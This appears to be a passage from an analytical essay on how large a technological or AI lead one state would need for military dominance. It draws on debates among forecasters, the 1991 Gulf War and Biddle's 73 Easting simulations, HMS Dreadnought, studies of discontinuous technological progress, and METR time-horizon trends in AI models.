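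Their views on a war between states were already close, and their remaining disagreement was mostly about companies. A company that keeps its inventions to itself gives up the money it could earn by selling them, and competitors that do sell may outgrow it, whereas a state can pay for a secret program out of taxes. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight a government, because it might gain control of one through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery".

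Christiano's comment did not say how long "eventually" might be. In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, his best guess was that a 4-year lead in nuclear weapons would be decisive and a 2-year lead would not. He thought the lead needed was much shorter than for any other technology. He saw nuclear weapons as an unusually strong case of abrupt change because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, with nothing in between. He also asked people who knew the history better to correct him.

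Several readers objected that the United States had held almost exactly this lead. It tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945 and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949, yet the Americans did not dominate the Soviets in between. As late as 1948 they had fewer than 100 bombs, and new jet fighters might have shot down the slow aircraft that carried them. One reader thought a decisive advantage would have taken ten years. Others believed that the United States had such an advantage and chose not to use it. The outcome fits both explanations, so it can't confirm Christiano's figure. But production clearly mattered, because the United States could use its lead in bomb design only to the extent that it had built bombs and the aircraft to carry them.

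One reader concluded that the atomic bomb is a poor analogy for AI, because a developer can copy finished software at almost no cost. Another answered that AI still has to move physical objects to do serious damage.

### One to three years of superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that "a lead of a year or two or three" in superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than humans, could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He estimated that the coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's.

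Aschenbrenner expected AI to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which is a little over ten times the normal speed. At ten times the normal speed, a lead of two to three years would equal the gap he saw in 1991, which was 20 to 30 years of normal progress. A one-year lead would equal only 10 years, and it would match the 1991 gap only if progress ran at 20 to 30 times the normal speed. A six-month lead would require 40 to 60 times the normal speed.

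His case for such speeds is strongest for research on AI itself. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, another part of the series, he estimates that automated researchers could make a decade's worth of improvements to algorithms in less than a year. He considers three obstacles and thinks none would definitively slow things down: limited computing power for experiments, work that still depends on humans, and ideas that become harder to find. But researchers can test an algorithm entirely on a computer, while they have to test a new torpedo in the water, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithms does not imply the same speed-up in weapons.

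Production and testing may hold back the overall pace even more. Suppose a new missile takes ten years: five for research, two for testing and three for mass production. If AI makes only the research ten times faster, the missile still takes five and a half years. Making research a hundred times faster would save less than six more months. New missiles would arrive about twice as fast, so by Kokotajlo's proportional rule the decisive lead would fall from 30 years to between 15 and 17, rather than to 3 years or less.

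Aschenbrenner argues that AI would transform production as well. Robots would build factories that build more robots, and the leader would end up with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. He concedes that many frictions could slow this. The leader would first have to build those factories with the machines and workers it already had, and a rival could use the time to catch up. Pimpale, an individual analyst, estimates in the blog post *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient AI lead into a military breakout. On that estimate, a lead of one to three years might run out before the country achieved a breakout.

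Software for existing weapons avoids much of this delay. The AI company Anthropic argues in *2028* (2026) that a government could field new abilities in targeting, hacking or drone coordination "in weeks, not years", but The Cipher Brief holds that armed forces take years to absorb AI. Both could be right, since updating a drone's software is far quicker than reorganizing the brigade that uses it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in this argument, because it competes with the Chinese developers whose access to chips it wants governments to restrict. Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a lead of "mere months" could be enough to decide a war also depends on methods that require little manufacturing, chiefly hacking, small drone swarms and biological weapons.

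Testing takes longer when failure would be catastrophic. In a podcast interview summarized in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the guests argue that testing a breakthrough and working it into doctrine take far longer than making it. They were discussing a first strike on a nuclear power, where a mistake could bring nuclear retaliation. By contrast, an army can try new drone software in combat, lose a few drones and fix the software the next day.

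### How many levels ahead

One formula links the question that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raised, whether dominance takes a lead of one capability level or many, to Kokotajlo's question about time:

time lead needed = number of levels needed × time between levels

If dominance takes 15 levels and a new level arrives every four months, the leader has to be five years ahead. If a new level arrives every two weeks, a 30-week lead is enough. If dominance takes only one level, the lead needed falls to between two weeks and four months. Even if Aschenbrenner is right about the speed of progress, he could therefore be underestimating the lead required, because dominance may take more levels than he assumes.

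No one has measured how many levels of lead are needed, but winning one battle probably takes far fewer than achieving world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a lead of many levels would be hard to build. Citing work by Brundage and Werner, they note that extra data and computing power may bring diminishing returns. Each advance then takes the leader more resources than a follower needs to catch up, and the follower can also steal or imitate the leader's models. A rival that fears falling too far behind might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. The leader might also lose control of its AI, in which case no government would hold the advantage.

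Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case is weakest if AI begins to do AI research. Better AI could then find better algorithms, which would produce still better AI, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the AI policy institute IAPS, argues that a small lead could then grow rapidly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that this could open a large gap, unless each round of improvement brings less than the one before. They add that such rapid progress would make a loss of control more likely.

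### Opponents who adapt

Even a commander with a perfect planner faces an enemy who is trying to be unpredictable. Weisiger (2025) bases the case against easy victories on this point in the Perry World House essay *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*. Game theorists call a plan that varies unpredictably a mixed strategy. Suppose an attacker can use either of two roads and the defender can block only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker gets through half the time, however intelligent its planner is.

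Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, applies the same reasoning to the German victory over France in 1940. The Germans deceived their enemies about where the main attack would come, but if French and British generals had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. Even the best plan an AI might have found would still have been a gamble. On defended ground, an AI might find the way through that loses the fewest lives, but many people could still die.

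The coin toss protects the defender only while the attacker cannot see which road is blocked. A better sensor might raise the attacker's success rate from 50% to 100%. Weisiger's argument therefore works better against an AI that only plans than against one that also improves sensors and weapons. Weisiger considers this possibility and answers that the enemy would develop countermeasures and would first target any system that gave a large advantage. The stronger side would have to keep replacing what it lost, so its rate of production would limit what its AI could achieve.

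How much countermeasures help depends on how quickly new generations arrive. Suppose a defender needs six months to counter each new system. If the attacker introduces one every two years, the defender has a counter three-quarters of the time. If the attacker introduces one every three months, the defender never catches up. Weisiger draws on wars in which both sides adapted at human speed, so the essay provides little evidence about the faster case. But Weisiger argues that AI well short of AGI would provide many of the benefits of speed, and an advanced opponent could have those too. AGI would then add much less against such an opponent than against an army unprepared for modern war.

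Weisiger also doubts that victory on the battlefield would settle the political dispute. The United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq despite its military strength.

### The premises still in dispute

Kokotajlo still maintained that a 30-year lead was decisive in the industrial era and that the required lead shrinks as progress accelerates. Weisiger's argument challenges the first claim for wars between advanced powers. The second is true only if testing and production speed up along with research.

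The most contested premise is still that a lead could last. Kokotajlo has since offered a new defense of it in the discussion under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. He argued that if progress ran at 100 times normal speed, a six-month lead would equal a 50-year military lead. Rivals could buy the leader's products and take them apart, but human engineers would need months or years to copy them, and by then the products would be obsolete. If he is right, progress would no longer help the leader and the follower equally, because the follower could not absorb most of it in time.

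Davidson replied that the rivals would have advanced AI too. He saw no reason why AI should speed up copying less than invention, since someone copying a machine starts with more clues than its inventor had. Kokotajlo answered that during an intelligence explosion, AI six months behind would be far weaker. Davidson then estimated that the gap might equal having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and agreed that copying could plausibly be too slow.

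Kokotajlo and Davidson still disagreed about how fast industry could grow. If AI software reaches a plateau while the industrial build-up takes many more years, the followers get nearly equal AI in time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected the build-up to be too fast for that, though he described his published forecast of it as an "extremely unconfident best guess". Davidson thought it was hard to know whether factories and robots could double in less than three months so soon after the software breakthrough.

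The size of today's lead is less disputed. Anthropic puts the American lead over China at several months or more, in line with the three to seven months that The Cipher Brief reports. For that lead to equal 30 years of normal military progress, progress would have to run roughly 50 to 120 times faster than normal. Anthropic believes that tighter export controls and a crackdown on copying could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months, which it calls "enormously advantageous" but not decisive. A lead that long would equal 30 years of normal progress if progress ran 15 to 30 times faster.

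## Historical generation gaps: the Gulf War and the Dreadnought

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led Coalition drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991. Because the Coalition lost so few people, Aschenbrenner later used the war as a measure of what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. It is a good measure only to the extent that the result came from technology. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, argues that better weapons produced such a result only because the Iraqis made mistakes that those weapons could exploit.

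The Coalition deployed 795,000 troops, of whom 240 died, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israeli forces had suffered more than ten times that death rate in their celebrated victory of 1967, and German forces more than twenty times that rate in their conquests of Poland and France. Almost nobody expected so few deaths. The Dupuy Institute's *Assessing the 1990-1991 Gulf War Forecasts* (2016) collects the predictions:

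| Forecast | Method | US killed | US killed and wounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barry Posen, November 1990 | Casualty rates from 1944, 1967 and 1973 | 1,000 in the better case | 4,000 to 10,000 |
| Joshua Epstein, December 1990 | Combat model | 1,049 to 4,136 | 3,000 to 16,000 |
| US military medical staff, December 1990 (reported) | Not known | 7,000 | 20,000 |
| John Mearsheimer, January 1991 | Judgment of each army's quality | Under 1,000 | No figure |
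| Actual result | | 148 | |

Some early official estimates probably assumed a frontal attack by a much smaller force. But in mid-February, after the reinforcements had arrived and the plan had changed, the Army's personnel command still expected 20,000 American casualties in the first five days of fighting. Mearsheimer came closest by judging how well the two armies would fight, without using a model.

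### The Battle of 73 Easting

The Coalition bombed Iraq and its army for about six weeks before its ground forces attacked on February 24. Iraqi conscripts near the border surrendered in large numbers. Farther back, divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, took up blocking positions to protect the army's retreat, and the US VII Corps attacked them head on. In about 41 hours, VII Corps destroyed as many as 1,350 tanks and 1,224 armored troop carriers, and lost no more than 36 armored vehicles to enemy fire. The loss-exchange ratio was around 70. If the two forces had been equal in size, Lanchester's square law would require one to be at least 35 times as effective as the other to produce that ratio.

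The opening battle, 73 Easting, was named after a line on the map. On the afternoon of February 26, in a sandstorm, three troops of the US 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment ran into a brigade of the Guard's Tawakalna Division. The lead troop, under Captain H. R. McMaster, had nine M1 tanks and twelve lightly armored Bradley fighting vehicles. It attacked at once and hit 37 Soviet-designed T-72 tanks and 32 other armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. By the end of the battle, the Americans had destroyed 113 armored vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one of its crew, and friendly fire destroyed a second American vehicle.

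### Explanations that fall short

The Marines' tank losses are evidence against the usual explanation that better equipment kept losses low. The Army's M1A1 tank had a powerful 120 mm gun, advanced armor, and thermal sights, which detect heat and so work at night and through blowing sand. The two Marine divisions fought mainly in M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, most of them without thermal sights, but lost fewer tanks than the Army, both in number and as a share of their force.

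This comparison counts against the M1A1 as the explanation, but not against technology in general, because the Marines also had air support that Iraq could not challenge. The Marine Corps itself estimated that most of the armored vehicles destroyed on its front were empty, and Biddle thinks the air attacks were one reason they were empty.

At the National Training Center in California's Mojave Desert, visiting Army units with M1A1s fight mock battles against a resident unit that plays an enemy equipped with T-72s. Biddle reports that the resident unit has won almost all of hundreds of these battles. It trains constantly and knows the ground, advantages that few real enemies would have, so its record is a poor forecast of a war. But the record does show that M1A1s can lose to T-72s, depending on who is in them.

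The main rival explanation was that the Iraqis hardly fought. Mueller (1995), in *The Perfect Enemy*, attributes the result far more to low Iraqi morale and poor leadership than to American firepower or tactics. Remnants of one Iraqi company surrendered to a newspaper reporter. A congressional study estimated that Iraq had only about 183,000 troops in the area when the ground war began, a third of the 545,000 the US military had counted at the start of the bombing.

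Mueller's account fits the conscripts at the border much better than it fits the Republican Guard. At 73 Easting, American crews heard bullets rattling off their vehicles. In some places, Guard infantry stayed hidden until the Americans had driven past, then fired rockets at them from behind. After dark, the Tawakalna Division counterattacked in several waves. Bourque's *Correcting Myths about the Persian Gulf War* lists the belief that bombing had essentially destroyed the Iraqi army as one of the war's lingering myths. By Biddle's lowest estimate, 600 Iraqi tanks and 600 other armored vehicles resisted, but the Coalition lost only about 15 tanks and perhaps 25 other armored vehicles. By comparison, Arab armies with 2,250 tanks destroyed about 300 Israeli tanks in 1967.

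Poor training cannot fully explain this either. The Italians in North Africa in 1941 and the Argentine conscripts in the Falklands in 1982 were also badly outclassed, yet they inflicted losses at ten or more times the Iraqi rate.

### How new weapons punished old mistakes

Biddle argues that skill and technology multiplied each other's effects. Western armies dig their tanks into the ground and hide the soil they remove. The Guard instead piled sand into banks around its vehicles. On the flat desert, American gunners could see these banks from thousands of meters away and knew where to aim. The banks also gave no protection. American crews watched their shells pass through the sand and the vehicle behind it, then keep going.

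The Guard's outposts also failed to warn the main force, although a one-word radio message would have been enough. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had learned to shelter away from their vehicles, and many mistook the first explosions for another air raid. In one sector, the Americans observed no return fire until 18 minutes after first contact with the main Iraqi line. By then, dozens of Iraqi vehicles along the front were burning.

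Such mistakes would have hurt any army in the twentieth century. But to exploit them, an attacker with older tanks would have had to come within about 1,000 meters in daylight, and would have given the defenders more chances to shoot back. In the sandstorm, the thermal sights let the Americans see at least 1,600 meters farther than the Iraqis. American crews also used their equipment very well, hitting with 85% of their shots.

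### Refighting the battle in a simulation

73 Easting was unusually well documented. Researchers surveyed the battlefield soon afterward, interviewed participants and reconstructed the movements of individual vehicles. Christenson and Zirkle (1992), in *73 Easting Battle Replication*, describe entering this record by hand into Janus, an Army simulation that can represent each tank separately. Biddle used Janus to see what would have happened if the Iraqis had made fewer mistakes or the Americans had brought less advanced equipment.

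He varied five things: whether the Iraqis dug in properly, whether their outposts gave a warning, whether the Americans had thermal sights, whether the Americans controlled the air after suppressing Iraqi air defenses, and whether American units arrived together. In the table below, air control means that Iraqi crews are away from their vehicles unless somebody warns them. It doesn't add bombing during the battle. The Americans start with 68 armored vehicles.

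| Run | Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | US thermal sights | US air control | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical case | Sand banks | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| A | Dug in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Almost 50 |
| B | Dug in | No | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| C | Sand banks | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 2 |
| D | Sand banks | Yes | No | Yes | 39 |
| E | Sand banks | No | No | Yes | 16 |
| F | Sand banks | No | No | No | 40 |
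| G (US units strung out over 30 km) | Sand banks | No | Yes | Yes | More than 25 |

In run A, Iraqi tanks wait in holes deep enough to hide the whole vehicle while their commanders watch from the hatch. The tanks drive up a ramp to fire only once their commanders can see the Americans. Until then the American thermal sights have nothing to detect, so the fighting starts at short range, with the Iraqi crews ready. Iraqi losses fall from 86 vehicles to about 30. The loss-exchange ratio falls from 43 Iraqi vehicles lost per American vehicle to about 0.6, although neither side's weapons have changed.

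Correcting both Iraqi mistakes has a much larger effect than the two separate corrections added together. Correcting the positions alone raises American losses from two vehicles to five, and correcting the warning alone barely raises them. Correcting both raises them to almost fifty, because either mistake is enough to lose the battle. A defender who steadily improves would therefore see little benefit until it corrected its last serious error, which is a threshold effect in skill.

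The value of thermal sights also depends on the Iraqis' mistakes. When the Iraqis make both errors, the sights save the Americans 14 vehicles (the historical case compared with run E). When the Iraqis have a warning but still sit behind sand banks, the sights save about 37 (run C compared with run D). None of these runs pairs a well-handled defense with an attacker that lacks thermal sights, so they don't show how much the sights would help against a skilled opponent.

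A simulation that reproduces the real battle may not be reliable for other battles. Christenson and Zirkle planned from the outset to adjust the model's settings until its results matched history, so the match is weak evidence that the model is accurate. Janus also gives every crew American-level skill unless its users specify otherwise, so the Iraqis in run A are a first-rate army with T-72s, far better than the real Iraqi army would have been if it had only fixed two mistakes. The figure of almost fifty losses also depends on the defenders being able to hide completely. When the US Army ran its own version with shallower holes that always left the turret exposed, better positions helped the Iraqis much less.

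Biddle concludes that advanced weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but change wars between equally skilled armies much less. On this view, an AI system that spotted exposed vehicles slightly sooner could ruin an army that leaves its vehicles in the open but barely affect one that hides them. AI might also narrow the gap if it helped an unskilled army choose better positions or pass on warnings in time.

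### The dispute over Biddle's account

Four analysts published objections in 1997, and Biddle answered them point by point in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). Daryl Press argued that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough by itself. At Burqan, Marines without the most advanced equipment repelled an Iraqi attack without loss. At Wadi al-Batin, the Iraqis fought at close range, where thermal sights mattered less, and still lost badly because, in Press's view, the M1's armor was nearly invulnerable.

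Biddle replied that Burqan was mostly a defensive battle, and that skilled defenders had repelled clumsy attacks almost without loss long before 1991. He sought to explain instead how attackers broke through prepared positions with so few losses. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 T-72s scored between four and eleven hits at point-blank range, yet the Iraqis still knocked out four M1A1s. Better gunners who aimed at the thinner side armor would presumably have destroyed more. German gunners in the Second World War scored 70% of their hits on American Sherman tanks from the side or rear.

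Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected that Biddle's analysis rested almost entirely on a simulation of one short battle. They credited the Coalition's better awareness of the situation and said air power had blinded the Iraqis and pinned them down. Biddle pointed out that the simulation took up only eight of the article's forty pages. Air power had not stopped the Iraqis from moving about five divisions into VII Corps' path, and they had fought just as poorly in the 1980s against Iran, which posed no serious threat from the air.

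The objection about the simulation has more force against Biddle's claim that a skilled defender with Iraqi weapons would have inflicted losses at least as high as the prewar forecasts. No Iraqi unit in 1991 fought with that much skill, so the direct evidence comes from the simulation and the desert exercises. His argument that technology alone cannot explain the result is stronger because it also draws on differences between the Marines and the Army and between 1991 and earlier wars.

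Thomas Keaney argued that revolutions in warfare usually come from encounters between unlike weapons, such as submarines and surface ships, and that a duel between tanks is not such an encounter. Biddle replied that unlike weapons have met in nearly every battle in history. He had already conceded in his original article that future weapons might change combat in ways that the 1991 war could not reveal. An AI-guided drone that hunts tanks could be such a weapon, so his conclusion that skilled armies are largely safe from new technology doesn't necessarily apply to it.

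In the same reply, Biddle suggested that the Iraqis would have done about as badly with American equipment. In his account, the destructive power of modern weapons matters more than one side's lead in them. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's comparison is weak, because the Coalition could have won almost as easily without a technological lead.

The American advantage lasted longer against weak opponents than against strong ones. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, it again lost very few people, about one in 2,500 according to Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts*. Russia and China had watched the 1991 war with alarm and built air defenses and long-range missiles in response. Malkasian writes that by the mid-2010s the US military generally accepted that it could no longer expect to dominate the air as it had against Iraq. By this account, the 1991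 advantage over major powers lasted no more than about 25 years, though no war between them and the United States tested it.

### HMS Dreadnought

In the 1991 Gulf War, much of the gap between the two sides came from Iraq's mistakes. The British battleship HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in December 1906, is closer to an example of a gap caused by a new generation of equipment alone. Contemporaries divided battleships into those built before it and those built after, and the older ones lost much of their military value within a few years.

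Almost every part of Dreadnought had a predecessor. British battleships had carried 12-inch guns since the 1890s, usually four of them alongside a collection of smaller guns. Dreadnought carried ten and could fire eight to either side. Charles Parsons had demonstrated his steam turbine in a small fast boat in 1897, and the Royal Navy had since tried turbines in destroyers and a light cruiser. Turbines gave Dreadnought a speed of 21 knots, about three more than earlier British battleships. Navies had also spent years improving their rangefinders and training gunners to hit at longer distances.

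The combination was not a secret either. The Italian naval designer Vittorio Cuniberti publicly proposed a battleship with a single size of heavy gun in 1903. The US Congress authorized two such ships in March 1905, seven months before Britain laid Dreadnought's keel. Japan began building one that May but ended up arming it with guns of two sizes, partly because it didn't have enough 12-inch guns.

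The heavy guns and the turbines were worth more together than separately. Gunners at long range corrected their aim by watching where their shells splashed, and the splashes were easier to read when the guns were identical than when several sizes fired at once. A battery of identical heavy guns therefore put more shells near the target. Smaller guns contributed little at such distances, so an older ship effectively fought with four guns against eight. The turbines made the newer ship three knots faster, so it could open or close the range by three nautical miles in an hour and stay at the distance that suited its guns. Either advantage alone would have given a captain much less control over the fight.

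Britain's head start was short. Germany's first dreadnought, Nassau, entered service in October 1909, less than three years after the British ship, and the first American ones followed early in 1910. Rivals matched the guns before the rest of the design, since these ships still used piston engines and were slower. But Britain had kept building and already had four dreadnoughts when Nassau joined the German fleet. By August 1914 it had 20 in service to Germany's 13. Its shipyards and budget had allowed it to turn its lead in design into a lead in numbers. The new standard also reduced the value of older battleships, and Britain had the most of those.

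Dreadnought never fought another battleship, and the only enemy vessel it sank was a German submarine, which it rammed in 1915. Two cruiser battles in 1914 come closer to a test of the generation gap. On November 1, off Chile, a German squadron led by the armored cruisers Scharnhorst and Gneisenau sank two older British cruisers and killed about 1,600 men without losing any of its own. Five weeks later, near the Falkland Islands, the same squadron met Invincible and Inflexible, battlecruisers that Britain had developed alongside Dreadnought with the same heavy guns and turbines. Germany lost four of its five cruisers and roughly 1,900 men, while Britain lost ten men.

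The German crews were among the best gunners in their navy and hit Invincible about twenty times, but their shells were too light to disable it. Skill helped them much less than it helped the simulated defenders of run A. A tank crew can dig in and wait until the enemy comes close, but a slower ship on open water cannot, and the faster ship chooses the range. Biddle's finding that skill can cancel a technological lead therefore depends on terrain and should hold less well at sea or in the air.

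Even at sea, numbers and practice could make up for the age of ships. In the Black Sea, several older Russian battleships had trained to fire together under one ship's direction. When they met the modern battlecruiser Goeben near the Bosporus in May 1915, they hit it and it withdrew.

### Sudden jumps in technological trends

Histories of famous weapons cannot show how common such breaks are. The research group AI Impacts tried to find out by measuring many kinds of technology in the same way. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives.

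For each trend, the researchers estimated the previous rate of progress and calculated how many years early each new record arrived. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made 100 years of progress in 5, so the record is 95 years early. The researchers called a jump of at least 10 years substantial and one of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new record plainly broke from it.

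They found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust, and four of those have some military connection:

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
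| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919, in a converted bomber | The same | 351 |
| Germany's Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |

Other military trends were smoother. Breech-loading rifles, which soldiers load from the rear, brought no jump in rate of fire, because other guns could already fire about as fast. The size of the Royal Navy's largest battleships jumped repeatedly between 1637 and 1876 when compared with steady or exponential growth, but the jumps disappear when compared with a curve that steepens faster than an exponential. That series ends thirty years before Dreadnought, which in any case was only moderately larger than the battleships it replaced.

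Two of the four military jumps came from gradual progress that crossed a threshold. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that airplanes gained speed and range year by year after 1903. They could not set a transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When one did in 1919, it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record reflected sixteen years of improvement all at once.

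The ballistic missile is a similar case. It coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross an ocean only if it is moving extremely fast when its engines shut off. Rockets with shorter ranges did not count as ocean crossings, and the first one that could cross was bound to beat every airplane by a wide margin. Grace notes that an observer who tracked rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. The same approach could work for AI. A chart of successful military operations might show no progress until a system meets the last requirement, so tracking each requirement separately would give earlier warning of the change.

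A large jump in a measurement may still have little military effect. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record known to the researchers was about one mile, and it hit Paris from 75 miles away. But its shells carried little explosive, its barrel wore out quickly and it was accurate enough only to hit a city. AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 jumps per trend in single features of products, such as size or height, compared with 0.7 in its other measures. Designers can push one feature to an extreme by sacrificing others, as the builders of the Paris Gun did. In Dreadnought, by contrast, modest changes in the parts produced a large change in the value of the whole ship.

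The study found at least one large, robust jump in 32% of its trends, but the researchers had deliberately looked for trends likely to contain such jumps, so they treat the figure as something like an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count, which found "big" jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, or 24%, under a looser definition. Both figures cover technology over long periods, so neither gives the chance that next year's model will break from the trend, let alone that it will win a war.

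The Gulf War and the Dreadnought are also selected cases, since historians study them because they were extreme. One such case is enough to refute the claim that steady improvements never combine into a large military gap, and studying it closely can show how the gap arose. But these cases can't show how often such gaps arise. Suppose armed forces made 1,000 upgrades over a century and five led to a rout. A historian who examined only the routs would find an important new weapon in each one, and might describe it accurately, but only 0.5% of the upgrades would have led to a rout.

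Selection can also hide large gaps, because a government that knows it is hopelessly behind may give in without a fight. A fair estimate would have to include both those cases and the many upgrades that changed nothing, but nobody has compiled such a list.

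## Tests of AI models: steady averages and sudden successes

AI testing provides a more complete record than we have of weapon upgrades and their effects, because testers give successive models the same tasks and record the failures as well as the successes. Average scores over many tasks have mostly risen steadily. Whether testers notice a sudden gain on a single task depends partly on how they score it.

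### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known claim of sudden gains concerned large language models, which learn from text and underlie most general AI systems. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On some tests, including arithmetic, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded that no one could predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. An army would have the same problem predicting what its opponent's next model will do.

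Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, traced many of the jumps to the way the tests were scored. The usual test of addition gave a model credit only if the whole answer was correct. When they instead measured how far each answer was from the right one, performance improved gradually with model size. If a model's chance of getting each digit right rises from 60% to 90%, its chance of getting every digit of a five-digit answer right rises from 8% to 59%. They also gave the smaller models many more questions and found that some could already do the sums occasionally, which shorter tests had missed.

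Their work weakened the case that AI abilities appear suddenly, but all-or-nothing scoring still suits many military tasks. An intruder that gets past nine of a network's ten defenses has stolen nothing. The right scoring depends on whether anyone can use unfinished work. Partial credit is fair for a half-written supply plan because an officer can complete it, but a half-finished break-in may be worse than none because it can alert the defenders. Testers learn most by recording both kinds of score, because partial credit shows when a model is getting close to success.

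### Models one release apart

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares them by time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon reflects a task's difficulty rather than the AI's working time. Models usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

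When a new model has a horizon of 27 hours, a model released 3.6 months earlier has one of 13.5 hours. How much this difference matters on a given task depends on the task's length and on how quickly success rates fall as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. If so, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, and a model that completes half of all one-day tasks would complete a quarter of two-day tasks.

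Ord later withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because a risk that falls during the task matched the data better. One formula covers both versions:

success rate = 0.5^((task length ÷ time horizon)^k)

k is 1 when risk is constant and below 1 when risk falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton estimated k at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models. The table compares the two models at k = 1 and k = 0.7.

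| Task length | Older model (k = 1) | Newer model (k = 1) | Older model (k = 0.7) | Newer model (k = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 86% | 93% | 79% | 86% |
| 27 hours | 25% | 50% | 32% | 50% |
| 81 hours | 1.6% | 12.5% | 9% | 22% |

On three-hour tasks, an army would hardly notice the difference between the two models. On 81-hour tasks, the newer model succeeds eight times as often if the risk of failure stays constant during the task, but only two and a half times as often if the risk falls. The gap produced by the same steady doubling therefore grows with task length, and its size on long tasks depends on how the risk changes, which testers have not measured precisely.

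That number may not describe what happens within a task. Zhao proves that curves like METR's can arise when each task has a constant risk of failure but some tasks are harder than others. Easy tasks then make up most of the successes at long lengths, which makes the risk appear to fall. METR's data contain strong signs of such differences. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near its limit, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate can therefore mean that a model reliably handles some targets and never others. Trying again helps only where the result varies between attempts.

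A longer task can, however, make a model less reliable even in the early steps. Zhao had a small open model, Qwen3-8B, work through chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps were followed by 24 more. Most of the drop came from the longer list of numbers in the instructions. Similarly, an AI planner that performs well in a short exercise could make more mistakes at the start of a long campaign because it has more information to keep track of.

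In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), ten models made 23,392 attempts at tasks of different lengths. Their average success rate fell from 76% on short tasks to about 51% on tasks roughly four times as long. If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, the rate would have fallen to 34%. One model, Qwen3 30B, also started at 76% but fell to 22%. Constant risk is a fair first guess, but its predictions can be much too high or too low for a particular model.

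Weapons often need to work far more than half the time. If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, a model that completes half of all 27-hour tasks completes 99% of tasks only up to about 23 minutes long. If the risk falls as the task goes on, with k at 0.7, the limit is about 4 minutes. If the task lengths that models can handle kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would need roughly another 22 to 31 months to reach 99% on 27-hour tasks. These figures are extrapolations, since METR does not publish time horizons for 99% success. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

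How even the trend looks also depends on the units in which METR plots it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal steps the way a thermometer does. A straight line on a chart therefore can't show that each new model adds the same amount of useful ability.

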